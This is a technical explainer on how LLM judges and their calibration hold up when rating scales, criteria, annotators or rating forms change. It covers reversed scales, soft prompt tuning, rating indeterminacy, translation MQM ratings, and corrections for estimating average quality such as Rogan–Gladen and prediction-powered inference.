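Suppose a company's staff rate chatbot replies for politeness from 1 to 5, and an LLM judge also scores them for politeness. The table shows six hypothetical replies. The last three columns show the labels the same staff would give after three different changes to the rating form.

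| Reply | Judge's score | Politeness | Politeness, 1 is best | Politeness, stricter grades | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4.9 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4.6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4.6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| F | 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Reversing the scale replaces every label $y$ with $6-y$. A developer who knows about the reversal can apply the same formula to the old mapping's output without new labels. Renamed categories are just as easy to convert if the developer knows which new name corresponds to which old one. If not, the developer can match the names using a few labels per category, as with the nurse's "not medical".

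The stricter grades can't be worked out from the old labels, because replies A and C both used to get a 5 and now get different grades. The judge's scores for the two replies still differ, so a few new labels are enough to learn that 4.9 now means 5 and 4.6 means 4. If the judge returned only whole numbers, both replies would score 5, and no mapping from scores to grades could give them different grades. In a model like Bridge, which uses cutoffs to turn a hidden quality score into a rating, the developer would only need to refit the four cutoffs.

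Asking about correctness instead of politeness changes which quality is being rated. Replies A and B are equally polite, so the judge gives both 4.9, but B gives the wrong refund date. Any mapping from the judge's score must predict the same correctness rating for both replies, and the best prediction is 3, which is two points off for each. More labels won't fix this. The judge needs a new prompt, new training or an additional score for correctness.

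Most real changes of criterion are less extreme, because outputs that are good by one criterion tend to be good by others. A mapping can also appear to work on a new criterion just because the most common label is the same, as probably happened between fluency and consistency in SummEval.

### When the judge misreads the scale

Sometimes the human labels stay the same but the judge uses a different definition. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop et al., 2026) studies this with FairBotBench, a set of conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. Three annotators rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for personalization, bias and toxicity. The best score was always 5, so a 5 for toxicity means the reply is completely polite.

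Four open models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,941 replies, once with a short rubric and once with the annotators' guideline. For the two larger models, the table shows Krippendorff's alpha between each model's toxicity scores and the average human rating.

| Judge | Short rubric | Short rubric, scores reversed afterwards | Annotators' guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.398 | – | 0.757 |
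| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.539 | 0.391 | 0.644 |

A negative alpha means the judge and the raters disagreed more than expected by chance. The short rubric and the guideline both define all five grades and make 5 the non-toxic end. But the short rubric describes the task as rating "the toxicity of the chatbot's response on a scale of 1 to 5", which makes it natural to give a toxic reply a high number. The guideline's description of the scale begins with 1 as "worst" and 5 as "best".

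Llama had apparently used the scale backwards at least some of the time. Replacing each of its scores $s$ with $6-s$ raised alpha to 0.391, about four fifths of the improvement from the full guideline. The correction requires no fitting, but the developer has to notice the problem first.

Qwen gave mostly 1s and 2s, while people gave mostly 4s and 5s. Janusko and colleagues describe this as Qwen's scores collapsing into a small part of the scale. A judge using the scale backwards would produce much the same pattern, so reversal may be part of the problem too.

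The guideline improved agreement on toxicity for all four models, but its effects on bias and personalization were mixed, so longer instructions don't always improve agreement. They may have helped so much with toxicity because the short rubric was easiest to misread there.

#### Learning the definition from labels

Janusko and colleagues also let the judge learn the definition from labelled examples, by soft prompt tuning. A language model converts each word or piece of a word in its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An ordinary prompt can use only the embeddings of the pieces in the model's vocabulary. Soft prompt tuning puts $m$ extra lists of numbers in front of the prompt and lets training choose their values freely:

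$$(p_1, \dots, p_m, e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the embeddings of the rubric and the reply, and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the learned vectors. The model processes the whole sequence as usual, so the learned vectors can influence the score like an extra instruction, although they don't correspond to words. Training minimizes the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning but adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights. Janusko and colleagues trained a separate set of 32 vectors for each judge and criterion on 9,615 labelled replies. In Llama 3.1 8B each vector has 4,096 entries, so each set has 131,072 numbers to learn.

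With the short rubric still in the prompt, the learned vectors improved agreement in all 12 combinations of judge and criterion. They also did better than the annotators' guideline without vectors. For the smallest Qwen model, alpha on toxicity rose from −0.754 to 0.735. With the vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B beat two hosted models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three criteria. That comparison favors the vectors, because the hosted models received only the short rubric, not the guideline that had helped the open models so much. Janusko and colleagues also tried two ways of initializing the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test set.

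Some of the improvement over the worst judges did not depend on training. Random, untrained vectors also sometimes raised agreement, presumably by disrupting the judges' tendency to give nearly everything the same score. The trained vectors still beat the random ones in nearly every case.

In another experiment, Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric and trained the vectors without it. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly more than before on all three criteria, while Llama's alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. The Qwen comparison is imperfect because, without the rubric, they also forced the judge to choose among the five digits. Still, the vectors evidently contained a working definition of the labels. If the company later changes that definition, editing the written rubric may not be enough, because the vectors were trained on the old one, though Janusko and colleagues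 didn't test this.

#### The test on ToxiGen

The closest they came to a new definition was a test on ToxiGen, a benchmark of machine-generated statements with human toxicity ratings. ToxiGen's scale runs in the opposite direction, with 5 as the most toxic, so they replaced each human rating $y$ with $6-y$ before comparing. Without soft prompts, three of the four judges had a negative alpha on the 940 test items. Soft prompts trained on FairBotBench improved every judge. Qwen 3.5 9B reached the highest alpha, 0.619, followed by Llama 3.1 8B with 0.410.

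On FairBotBench, the same Qwen judge had an alpha above 0.757, so it lost some agreement on ToxiGen. The reason is unclear because the test changed nearly everything at once. ToxiGen has different annotators, different instructions, and isolated statements instead of replies to customers, so the judge saw a placeholder in place of the customer message. The ratings may also be distributed differently, which affects alpha even when a judge is equally good. The result shows that the vectors learned something about toxicity that is not specific to one dataset, but it doesn't show how well they would work with a new definition on the same texts.

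### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

If judges misread rubrics, it seems sensible to rewrite the unclear passages. Disagreement among several judges could reveal these passages without human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into small criteria, and the judges marked each development item as passing or failing each one. Han and Kim counted how often the ten pairs of judges disagreed on each criterion. The editor then rewrote the criteria with the most disagreement, at most half of those in a rubric and no more than five. Where possible, it added examples on which all the judges had agreed. As a control, the editor did the same to an equal number of criteria chosen at random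 from the rest.

Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before running the evaluation. The table shows the change from the original rubric, with 95% intervals. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro-F1 for HealthBench (medical conversations that physicians assessed) and Spearman's correlation for USR (replies in conversations).

| Dataset | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
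|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges clearly agreed more with one another, and the choice of criteria mattered, because alpha was 0.074 lower with random edits. But the judges didn't agree more with the experts. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher with random edits (a tau of 0.516 compared with 0.494), though the difference could be chance. The apparent decline on HealthBench is no longer significant after correcting for the nine comparisons, and the edits there affected only 15% of the items.

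An editor who rewrites an unclear criterion has to choose one reading without knowing which one the annotators used. Suppose a rubric asks for "only important information" and a summary includes one minor detail. The annotators and two of five judges accept the summary, while the other three judges reject it. The editor then rewrites the criterion to forbid all minor details, and all five judges reject the summary. Agreement among the judges rises from four of the ten pairs to all ten, but no judge now agrees with the annotators. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, and a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

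They did not test for equivalence, and the interval for SummEval includes both a small gain and a somewhat larger loss. Three of the judges and the editor come from the same company. The human labels predate the edits, so a clarified rubric could in principle be better without making the judges agree more with those labels.

One HealthBench criterion in their preliminary checks passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that one response asked follow-up questions and should fail, but then recorded that it met the criterion. It also recorded that a good response, which asked nothing, met the criterion. A lookup table could correct labels that were always reversed, but not these, because both responses received the same label.

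### Items with more than one reasonable label

A careful annotator may find two labels defensible for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Unlike disagreement between annotators, it can occur within one person. Most rating forms hide it by making people pick a single label. A form could instead have annotators select every label that could reasonably apply.

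Changing from one form to the other can reverse the ranking of two judges. A hypothetical example is asking many people, and two judges over repeated runs, whether the comment "You're being ridiculous" is toxic.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is | Both are | Picks "toxic" if forced | Includes "toxic" if free to choose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 90% |
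| Judge A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 90% |

When raters can pick every label that seems reasonable, Judge B's answers match people's exactly, while Judge A's share of answers that include "toxic" is off by 60 percentage points. When raters must pick one label, Judge A matches people exactly and Judge B does very badly, because people choose "not toxic" when both labels seem reasonable and Judge B chooses "toxic". The usual validation uses these forced choices, so it would have selected Judge A, even though a website that wants to hide any comment most people could reasonably call toxic should use Judge B.

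If $O$ is the share who pick "toxic" when forced, and $\beta$ is the share of the others who would have included it if they could, then the share who include it is

$$\Omega = O + \beta(1-O)$$

For the people in the table, $\beta$ is 60/70, or 0.86, and $\Omega$ is $0.30 + 0.86 \times 0.70 = 0.90$. Forced-choice labels give $O$ but not $\beta$, so the same 30% is compatible with any $\Omega$ from 30% to 100%, however many people answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that forced choices determine the underlying views only if the form gives every combination of reasonable labels its own option, such as a clearly defined "maybe".

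If $\beta$ is the same for every item, $\Omega$ is an increasing function of $O$, so the change of form resembles a change of boundaries, and a mapping with only one number can correct it. But $\beta$ varies if some comments are ambiguous and others are clear, so two items with the same $O$ can have different values of $\Omega$.

#### How much the form matters in practice

Guerdan and colleagues asked eight commercial models both kinds of question on 11 rating tasks. The models resolved ambiguous items very differently. For the fluency of SummEval summaries, estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

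For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when choices were forced. When choices were free, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which texts to block were 30% less consistent with people's. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated people's free choices by trying values of $\beta$ in the range they had found for the judges, keeping $\beta$ the same for all items in a task. The experiment shows that rankings can change by this much if people's $\beta$ is in the same range as the judges', but nobody had measured $\beta$ for people.

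An existing dataset may not need complete relabelling. In the simulations, about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate the relation between them, and judges selected using that estimate did almost as well as those selected with full information. When only forced choices were available, comparing the whole distribution of labels usually worked better than comparing only the most common label.

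### Criteria that change while people grade

A definition can also change while its wording stays the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which nine developers used a tool called EvalGen to assess a model that picked out people, companies and other well-known entities from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria for a language model's outputs, turns each one into an automatic check, either a short program or a prompt for an LLM judge, and selects the checks that best match the user's own grades.

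Two of the nine developers at first required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and gave a bad grade to any output containing an exception. After seeing more outputs, both decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. The study calls this criteria drift. Five of the nine reinterpreted a criterion like this, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem to deserve it, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

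A criterion that changes during grading is a problem for any method that fits a judge to the resulting labels. Suppose 40 outputs each contain two proper nouns and one other word. A developer marks the first 20 as bad, then relaxes the criterion and marks the other 20 as good. Nothing in the outputs distinguishes the two groups, so the best-fitting judge gives each output a 50% chance of being good. Yet all 40 are good by the final criterion and bad by the original one. Regrading the first 20 would solve this if the criterion has stopped changing by then.

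*Who Validates the Validators?* gives a reason to think that replacing the model may change the label definition as well as the items being rated, even if nobody edits the instructions. The developers in the study adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, so a new model's outputs could lead them to change their criteria again.

People can also mean different things by the same wording from the start. All nine developers wanted no entities with hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a check that only looked for the "#" character, which suited the second developer but not the first.

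Each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, and no one measured how much drift reduced a judge's accuracy. The study shows that drift happens among experienced developers, but not how common or harmful it is in a large annotation project with trained raters and a detailed guideline.

### Does the judge notice what a new criterion asks about?

A new criterion usually depends on some feature of the text, such as whether a claim goes further than its evidence. A new mapping or prompt won't help much if the judge doesn't respond to that feature. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims to test whether judges respond to such features.

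One example is the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope of the claim, and deleting "may" makes it stronger. Both should make a judge more likely to object that the claim goes too far. Other edits change only the format, the style or the order of the words and should make no difference. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text and $T$ is an edit, the two measures are

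$$\begin{aligned}
\text{invariance} &= P\big(J(Tx) = J(x)\big) \quad \text{for edits that keep the correct verdict,} \\
\text{sensitivity} &= P\big(J(Tx) \neq J(x)\big) \quad \text{for edits that change it.}
\end{aligned}$$

Neither invariance nor sensitivity is enough alone. A judge would get a perfect score for invariance and zero for sensitivity by always returning the same verdict, and the opposite scores by changing its verdict after every edit.

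Three annotators judged whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original, without knowing which was the edit. This left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges for graded scores and set each judge's cutoff so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the edits that didn't change the claim. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that did change the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the latter, changing its verdict on 56%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 9%.

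The judges detected a wider scope more often than a stronger claim (38% compared with 26%), and this was true of all seven. They detected 45% of the edits that changed a word like "some" to one like "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". If a company revised its guideline to penalize overconfident wording, these judges would miss most of the cases the new rule covers, although their verdicts would look very stable under the usual robustness tests.

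All seven judges are fairly small or inexpensive models, so a frontier judge might do better. The cutoff also discards information, because a small score change that doesn't cross it counts as no reaction. A mapping that used the full scores might recover some of what the verdicts missed.

The annotation instructions didn't specify whether an edit makes a claim stronger if it only describes a person or thing more precisely. One annotator considered 32 of 46 such edits to be stronger claims, while the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues excluded these edits, but in a dataset with one annotator per item, their labels would have depended on which annotator was assigned to them.

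### Changing how people rate translations

Machine translation researchers have the longest experience with changing rating instructions, because they have compared systems and automatic quality measures in a yearly competition called WMT. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 competition using several rating methods.

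The original raters had scored each translation from 0 to 100. They were crowdworkers for Chinese to English, and researchers and translators for English to German. Freitag and colleagues had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the translations again from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking each error and classifying its type and severity. A formula then calculates the score by adding up penalties, so lower is better. A major error usually adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

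The table shows the ranks of a few of the translations. Each language pair had ten translations, except that the original Chinese-to-English ratings covered only nine.

| Translation | Original ratings | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German, Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese to English, second human translation | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
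| Chinese to English, DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

For ranking whole systems, the choice of raters mattered more than whether professionals gave a score or marked errors. The professionals' two rankings mostly agree, but crowdworkers using the professionals' 0 to 6 scale undervalued some human translations. One of these was a deliberately loosely worded paraphrase, and Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

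For single sentences, the professionals' scores and the MQM scores agreed much less, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5. If there are no ties, the two methods order a quarter of all pairs oppositely, and no increasing function from one scale to the other could correct that. Some of this disagreement is noise rather than a difference in definition. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of MQM raters of only about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English.

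#### What happened to the automatic measures

Freitag and colleagues then compared the competition's automatic quality measures, which are forerunners of LLM judges, with both sets of human ratings. The ranking of the measures changed completely from one set to the other. The next table shows the average Kendall's tau between the measures' rankings of systems and the human rankings.

| Translations compared | Original ratings | MQM |
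|---|---|---|
| English to German, machine only | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| English to German, with human translations | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Chinese to English, machine only | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Chinese to English, with human translations | 0.43 | 0.16 |

With only machine translations, the automatic measures looked better under the new ratings. Adding one or two human translations reversed this, because professionals clearly preferred the human translations but the measures didn't score them clearly higher. So if a test set leaves out the items on which two definitions differ, changing the definition can appear harmless or even helpful. The numbers are uncertain because each ranking contains at most ten translations, and most of the averages include correlations that could be due to chance.

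This isn't a clean test of transfer from one protocol to another, because the averages include older word-counting measures such as BLEU, which aren't fitted to human ratings. Freitag and colleagues also didn't fit a correction on one set of ratings and apply it to the other.

#### Keeping the details behind a label

Later WMT competitions commonly used MQM as the standard for testing automatic measures. In 2022, for example, 11 professional translators rated English to German and Chinese to English. Because MQM records individual errors rather than just a single score, a developer can change the scoring formula without having the texts rated again. Suppose one translation has a single major error and another has four minor ones. With the usual penalties, the first gets 5 penalty points and the second gets 4, so the second is better. If a company lowers the penalty for a major error to 3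 points, the first becomes better. The company can work this out from the old annotations, but couldn't from the total scores alone.

*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* presents a prompt that has an LLM judge identify major and minor errors as MQM raters do. When the penalties change, a developer can also recompute that judge's scores from the errors it listed. This works only if the new definition depends on errors that the judge was already asked to look for and can find.

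## Estimating average quality when the judge's errors may have changed

Often a developer needs only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would accept, rather than the right label for every item. This is easier because a judge that wrongly passes 50 answers and wrongly fails 50 others still gets the pass rate right. If the mistakes don't balance, the developer can use a labelled sample to estimate the error in the pass rate. But that error may be different on a new task, or with new annotators or label definitions.

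### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that labels answers "pass" or "fail". Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. If people would accept a share $\theta$ of the answers, the judge's pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts the good answers it passes, and the second counts the bad answers it passes by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives

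$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The earlier calculation for the strict judge under label shift was the same correction in another form.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and people accept 50% of the answers in the source and 80% in the target. The judge then passes 76% of the target answers ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$), and the correction returns $(0.76 + 0.8 - 1)/0.7 = 0.80$.

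A developer could use the same source labels in two other ways. One is to assume that people would accept 82% of the answers the judge passes and 11% of those it fails, as they do in the source. The judge passes 76% of the target answers, so the estimated share of good answers is $0.76 \times 0.82 + 0.24 \times 0.11 \approx 0.65$. This estimate is too low because good answers are more common in the target, where people accept 95% of the answers the judge passes and 33% of those it fails.

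The other way is to adjust the judge's pass rate by the average difference between the human and judge labels in the source. People accept 50% of the answers there and the judge passes 55%, so the developer subtracts 0.05 from the judge's pass rate in the target and gets 0.71. This adjustment goes in the wrong direction, because the judge's pass rate in the target is already 4 points too low. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but the target contains fewer bad answers for it to pass and more good answers for it to fail. A judge with these error rates overestimates the true rate when it is below two thirds and underestimates it when it is above.

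The table applies all three methods to four possible targets.

| Target | True rate | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Source meaning of each label | Source difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More good answers, same error rates | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| More passes, same meaning of each label | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| More good answers, specificity down to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
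| Same answers, new annotators accept 70% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rogan–Gladen requires that the judge still passes the same share of good answers and the same share of bad answers, which is true under label shift. The second method requires that people still accept the same share of the answers the judge passes and the same share of those it fails. The third requires only that the average difference between judge and human labels stays the same, but a change in the share of good answers alone usually alters it. The judge's pass rate is 76% in both of the first two rows, so it can't show which method is right.

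Specificity could fall to 0.5 because answers that the judge still passes fail under new annotators or a new definition. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then 0.89. The raw pass rate happens to be closer to the truth than any of the corrected estimates.

In the last row, neither the answers nor the judge has changed, so the judge still passes 55% of them. All three methods return 0.50, however the new annotators label the answers.

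### Evidence under label shift

Lee and colleagues, who argued that label shift is common when LLM judges are used, simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Half of the 1,000 test answers were correct. The correction used 200 labelled answers from a separate set, in which the share of correct answers varied from 25% to 75% across settings. Over 10,000 runs per setting, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was unbiased, while the other methods were biased whenever the share of correct answers differed between the two sets. The judge's error rates imply that when 25% of the labelled answers are correct, taking the gap between human and judge averages in the labelled set and adding it to the judge's test average gives 0.40 instead of 0.50. Assuming that each judge verdict is right as often in the test set as in the labelled set gives 0.32.

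The simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets, so the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real judges' error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues also corrected GPT-4.1 mini's estimates of how often people preferred each of six models on Chatbot Arena. The correction removed nearly all of the bias, but the labelled and test items came from random splits of the same data, so there was no shift between them.

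Landesberg and Narayan tested label shift with a real judge. GPT-4o mini compared 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and the first answer was better in about 51% of the test pairs. They varied this share from 30% to 70% in the labelled sample. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. Their own method, which maps the judge's continuous score to an expected label, was 0.14 too low at one end of the range and 0.14 too high at the other. Without a shift, their method was more accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. This experiment also changed only the label frequencies, which is the kind of shift Rogan–Gladen can handle.

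### The cost in precision

The denominator of the correction, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any error in the other numbers. If the judge has labelled a very large number of target answers, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

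where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the labelled sample. In the first row of the table, 100 of each give a 95% interval of about ±0.07. People who labelled 200 random target answers would get ±0.055 without using the judge at all.

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Lee and colleagues report that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone in this comparison. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. Even at 0.9, the judge has the advantage only when the true rate is between 0.17 and 0.83. The correction is therefore most useful when the source labels already exist and the developer can't get new ones, but without new labels the developer can't check whether the error rates have changed.

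### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also adds the average difference between human and judge labels, but it takes the difference from the target. The judge labels all $N$ target answers, and people label a random sample of $n$ of them. With $\hat{y}$ for the judge's label and $y$ for the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

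On average, this estimate equals the true rate however bad the judge is, because the judge's average plus the average difference is the human average. PPI would therefore be right on average in all four rows of the table. It doesn't need anything to carry over from the source, but the labelled answers must be a random sample of the target, and the target's annotators must label them using the target's definition.

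The judge's quality affects only the precision of the estimate. When $N$ is large, the estimate's variance is the variance of $y - \hat{y}$ divided by $n$. In the first row, the judge wrongly fails 8% of all answers and wrongly passes 4%, so $y - \hat{y}$ has a variance of $0.08 + 0.04 - 0.04^2 \approx 0.118$. The human labels alone have a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so the judge helps. When specificity falls to 0.5, the variance of $y - \hat{y}$ rises to 0.18, and the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

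A refinement called PPI++ lets the data determine how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average human label, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the judge's pass rates on all the target answers and on the labelled ones. If the judge passes more of the labelled answers than of the rest, the labelled sample is probably slightly better than average, and the second term lowers the estimate. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is about $\theta(1-\theta)J/(p(1-p))$, which is 0.61 in the first row and 0.43 in the third. With these values, 200 human labels combined with the judge give about the same precision as 350 human labels alone in the first row and 240 in the third. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026)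 compares the two approaches in theory and in simulations, and favours PPI++ over Rogan–Gladen because its variance is lower.

### When error rates differ between models

Developers often want to compare two models, and it is tempting to estimate the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied how this can fail. If sensitivity and specificity in the target differ from the source by $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$, the bias of Rogan–Gladen is

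$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

with $J$ from the source. For the drop in specificity from 0.8 to 0.5, this is $0.2 \times 0.3/0.7 \approx 0.09$, which accounts for the estimate of 0.89. Fiedler also proves that using PPI++ with only another model's labels doesn't avoid the problem. To be unbiased when the error rates are equal, it needs $\lambda = 1/J$, and the formula then becomes Rogan–Gladen.

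In the experiment, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key, not from people. A random third of the questions formed the labelled sample, and the rest formed the test set. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's.

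| Subject | Judge | True difference | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates | Rogan–Gladen, each model's own | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |
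| Engineering | Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |

PPI++ used labels for both models on only half of the labelled questions, so it needed no more labels than Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates. Rogan–Gladen with error rates estimated separately for each model needed twice as many.

In biology, Gemma 3 was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 22 to 33 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The correction used Qwen's error rates, so it counted the missing passes as wrong answers, and it multiplied the resulting error by 2.6 because $J$ was only 0.38. The bias formula gives an error of −0.46 in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy, compared with an actual error of −0.52.

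Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for biology ran from −0.64 to +0.53. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the gap, and with Mistral Large its interval missed the true difference. Fiedler sees this as a sign that no estimator can be trusted with such a poor judge. But PPI++ should be nearly unbiased for any judge if the labelled questions are chosen at random. The experiment used only one random split, and PPI++ made almost the same error with both judges, so the main cause may be an unlucky sample of questions.

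Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model before sharing error rates across models, and checking whether the difference, $\Delta J$, is close to zero. This check gave a clear warning in biology. In maths and engineering, the intervals for $\Delta J$ included zero, but with Mistral Large the shared correction still produced confident differences between models that were almost equally accurate.

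The problem arises partly because sensitivity and specificity can change in opposite directions, which biases the correction but leaves $J$ about the same. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, a statistically clear difference, while its sensitivity was 0.06 higher. Comparing each rate separately between Gemma 3 and Qwen would have revealed the problem.

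In Fiedler's simulations, $J$ was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. When this gap was largest, the shared correction was more biased than the raw judge.

Some changes in the judge's error rates can be corrected. Suppose the judge fails 90% of bad short answers but only 40% of bad long ones. If 80% of the bad answers in the source are short, its specificity there is 0.8. If only 20% of the bad answers in the target are short, its specificity there is 0.5. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate, and then averaging over the groups. This removes the bias in the example as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity within each group stay the same. It wouldn't help if specificity had fallen because new annotators were stricter about answers of every length.

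### Testing whether a mapping gives the right average

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, includes a test of whether an old mapping still gives the right average. The developer fits a mapping $f$ from the judge's score $S$, and optionally other features $X$ such as length, to the label $Y$, using one chatbot's answers. For a new chatbot, the error in the estimated average is exactly the mean residual:

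$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(S,X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y - f(S,X)]$$

The developer labels a random sample of the new chatbot's answers and tests whether the mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new chatbot. If the test fails, the developer should either refit the mapping or not report an absolute score.

In the experiment with GPT-5's labels, the three versions that passed the test differed from the original chatbot in random seed, system prompt or model size. The deliberately unhelpful version, whose average quality the mapping had overestimated by 0.31, failed.

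An error of 0.31 is easy to detect. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels would give a 95% interval of about ±0.04, so the test would often miss an error of 0.03. Passing the test therefore rules out large errors, but not smaller ones that could still reverse a close comparison. In a separate experiment on code, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065, which a test with 50 labels could miss.

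A developer who has these labels can also add the mean residual to the estimate, which is PPI with the mapped score in place of the judge's label. Landesberg and Narayan generally prefer refitting, because adding a constant corrects only the average. But adding the constant is enough when the developer needs only the average, whether or not the test passes.

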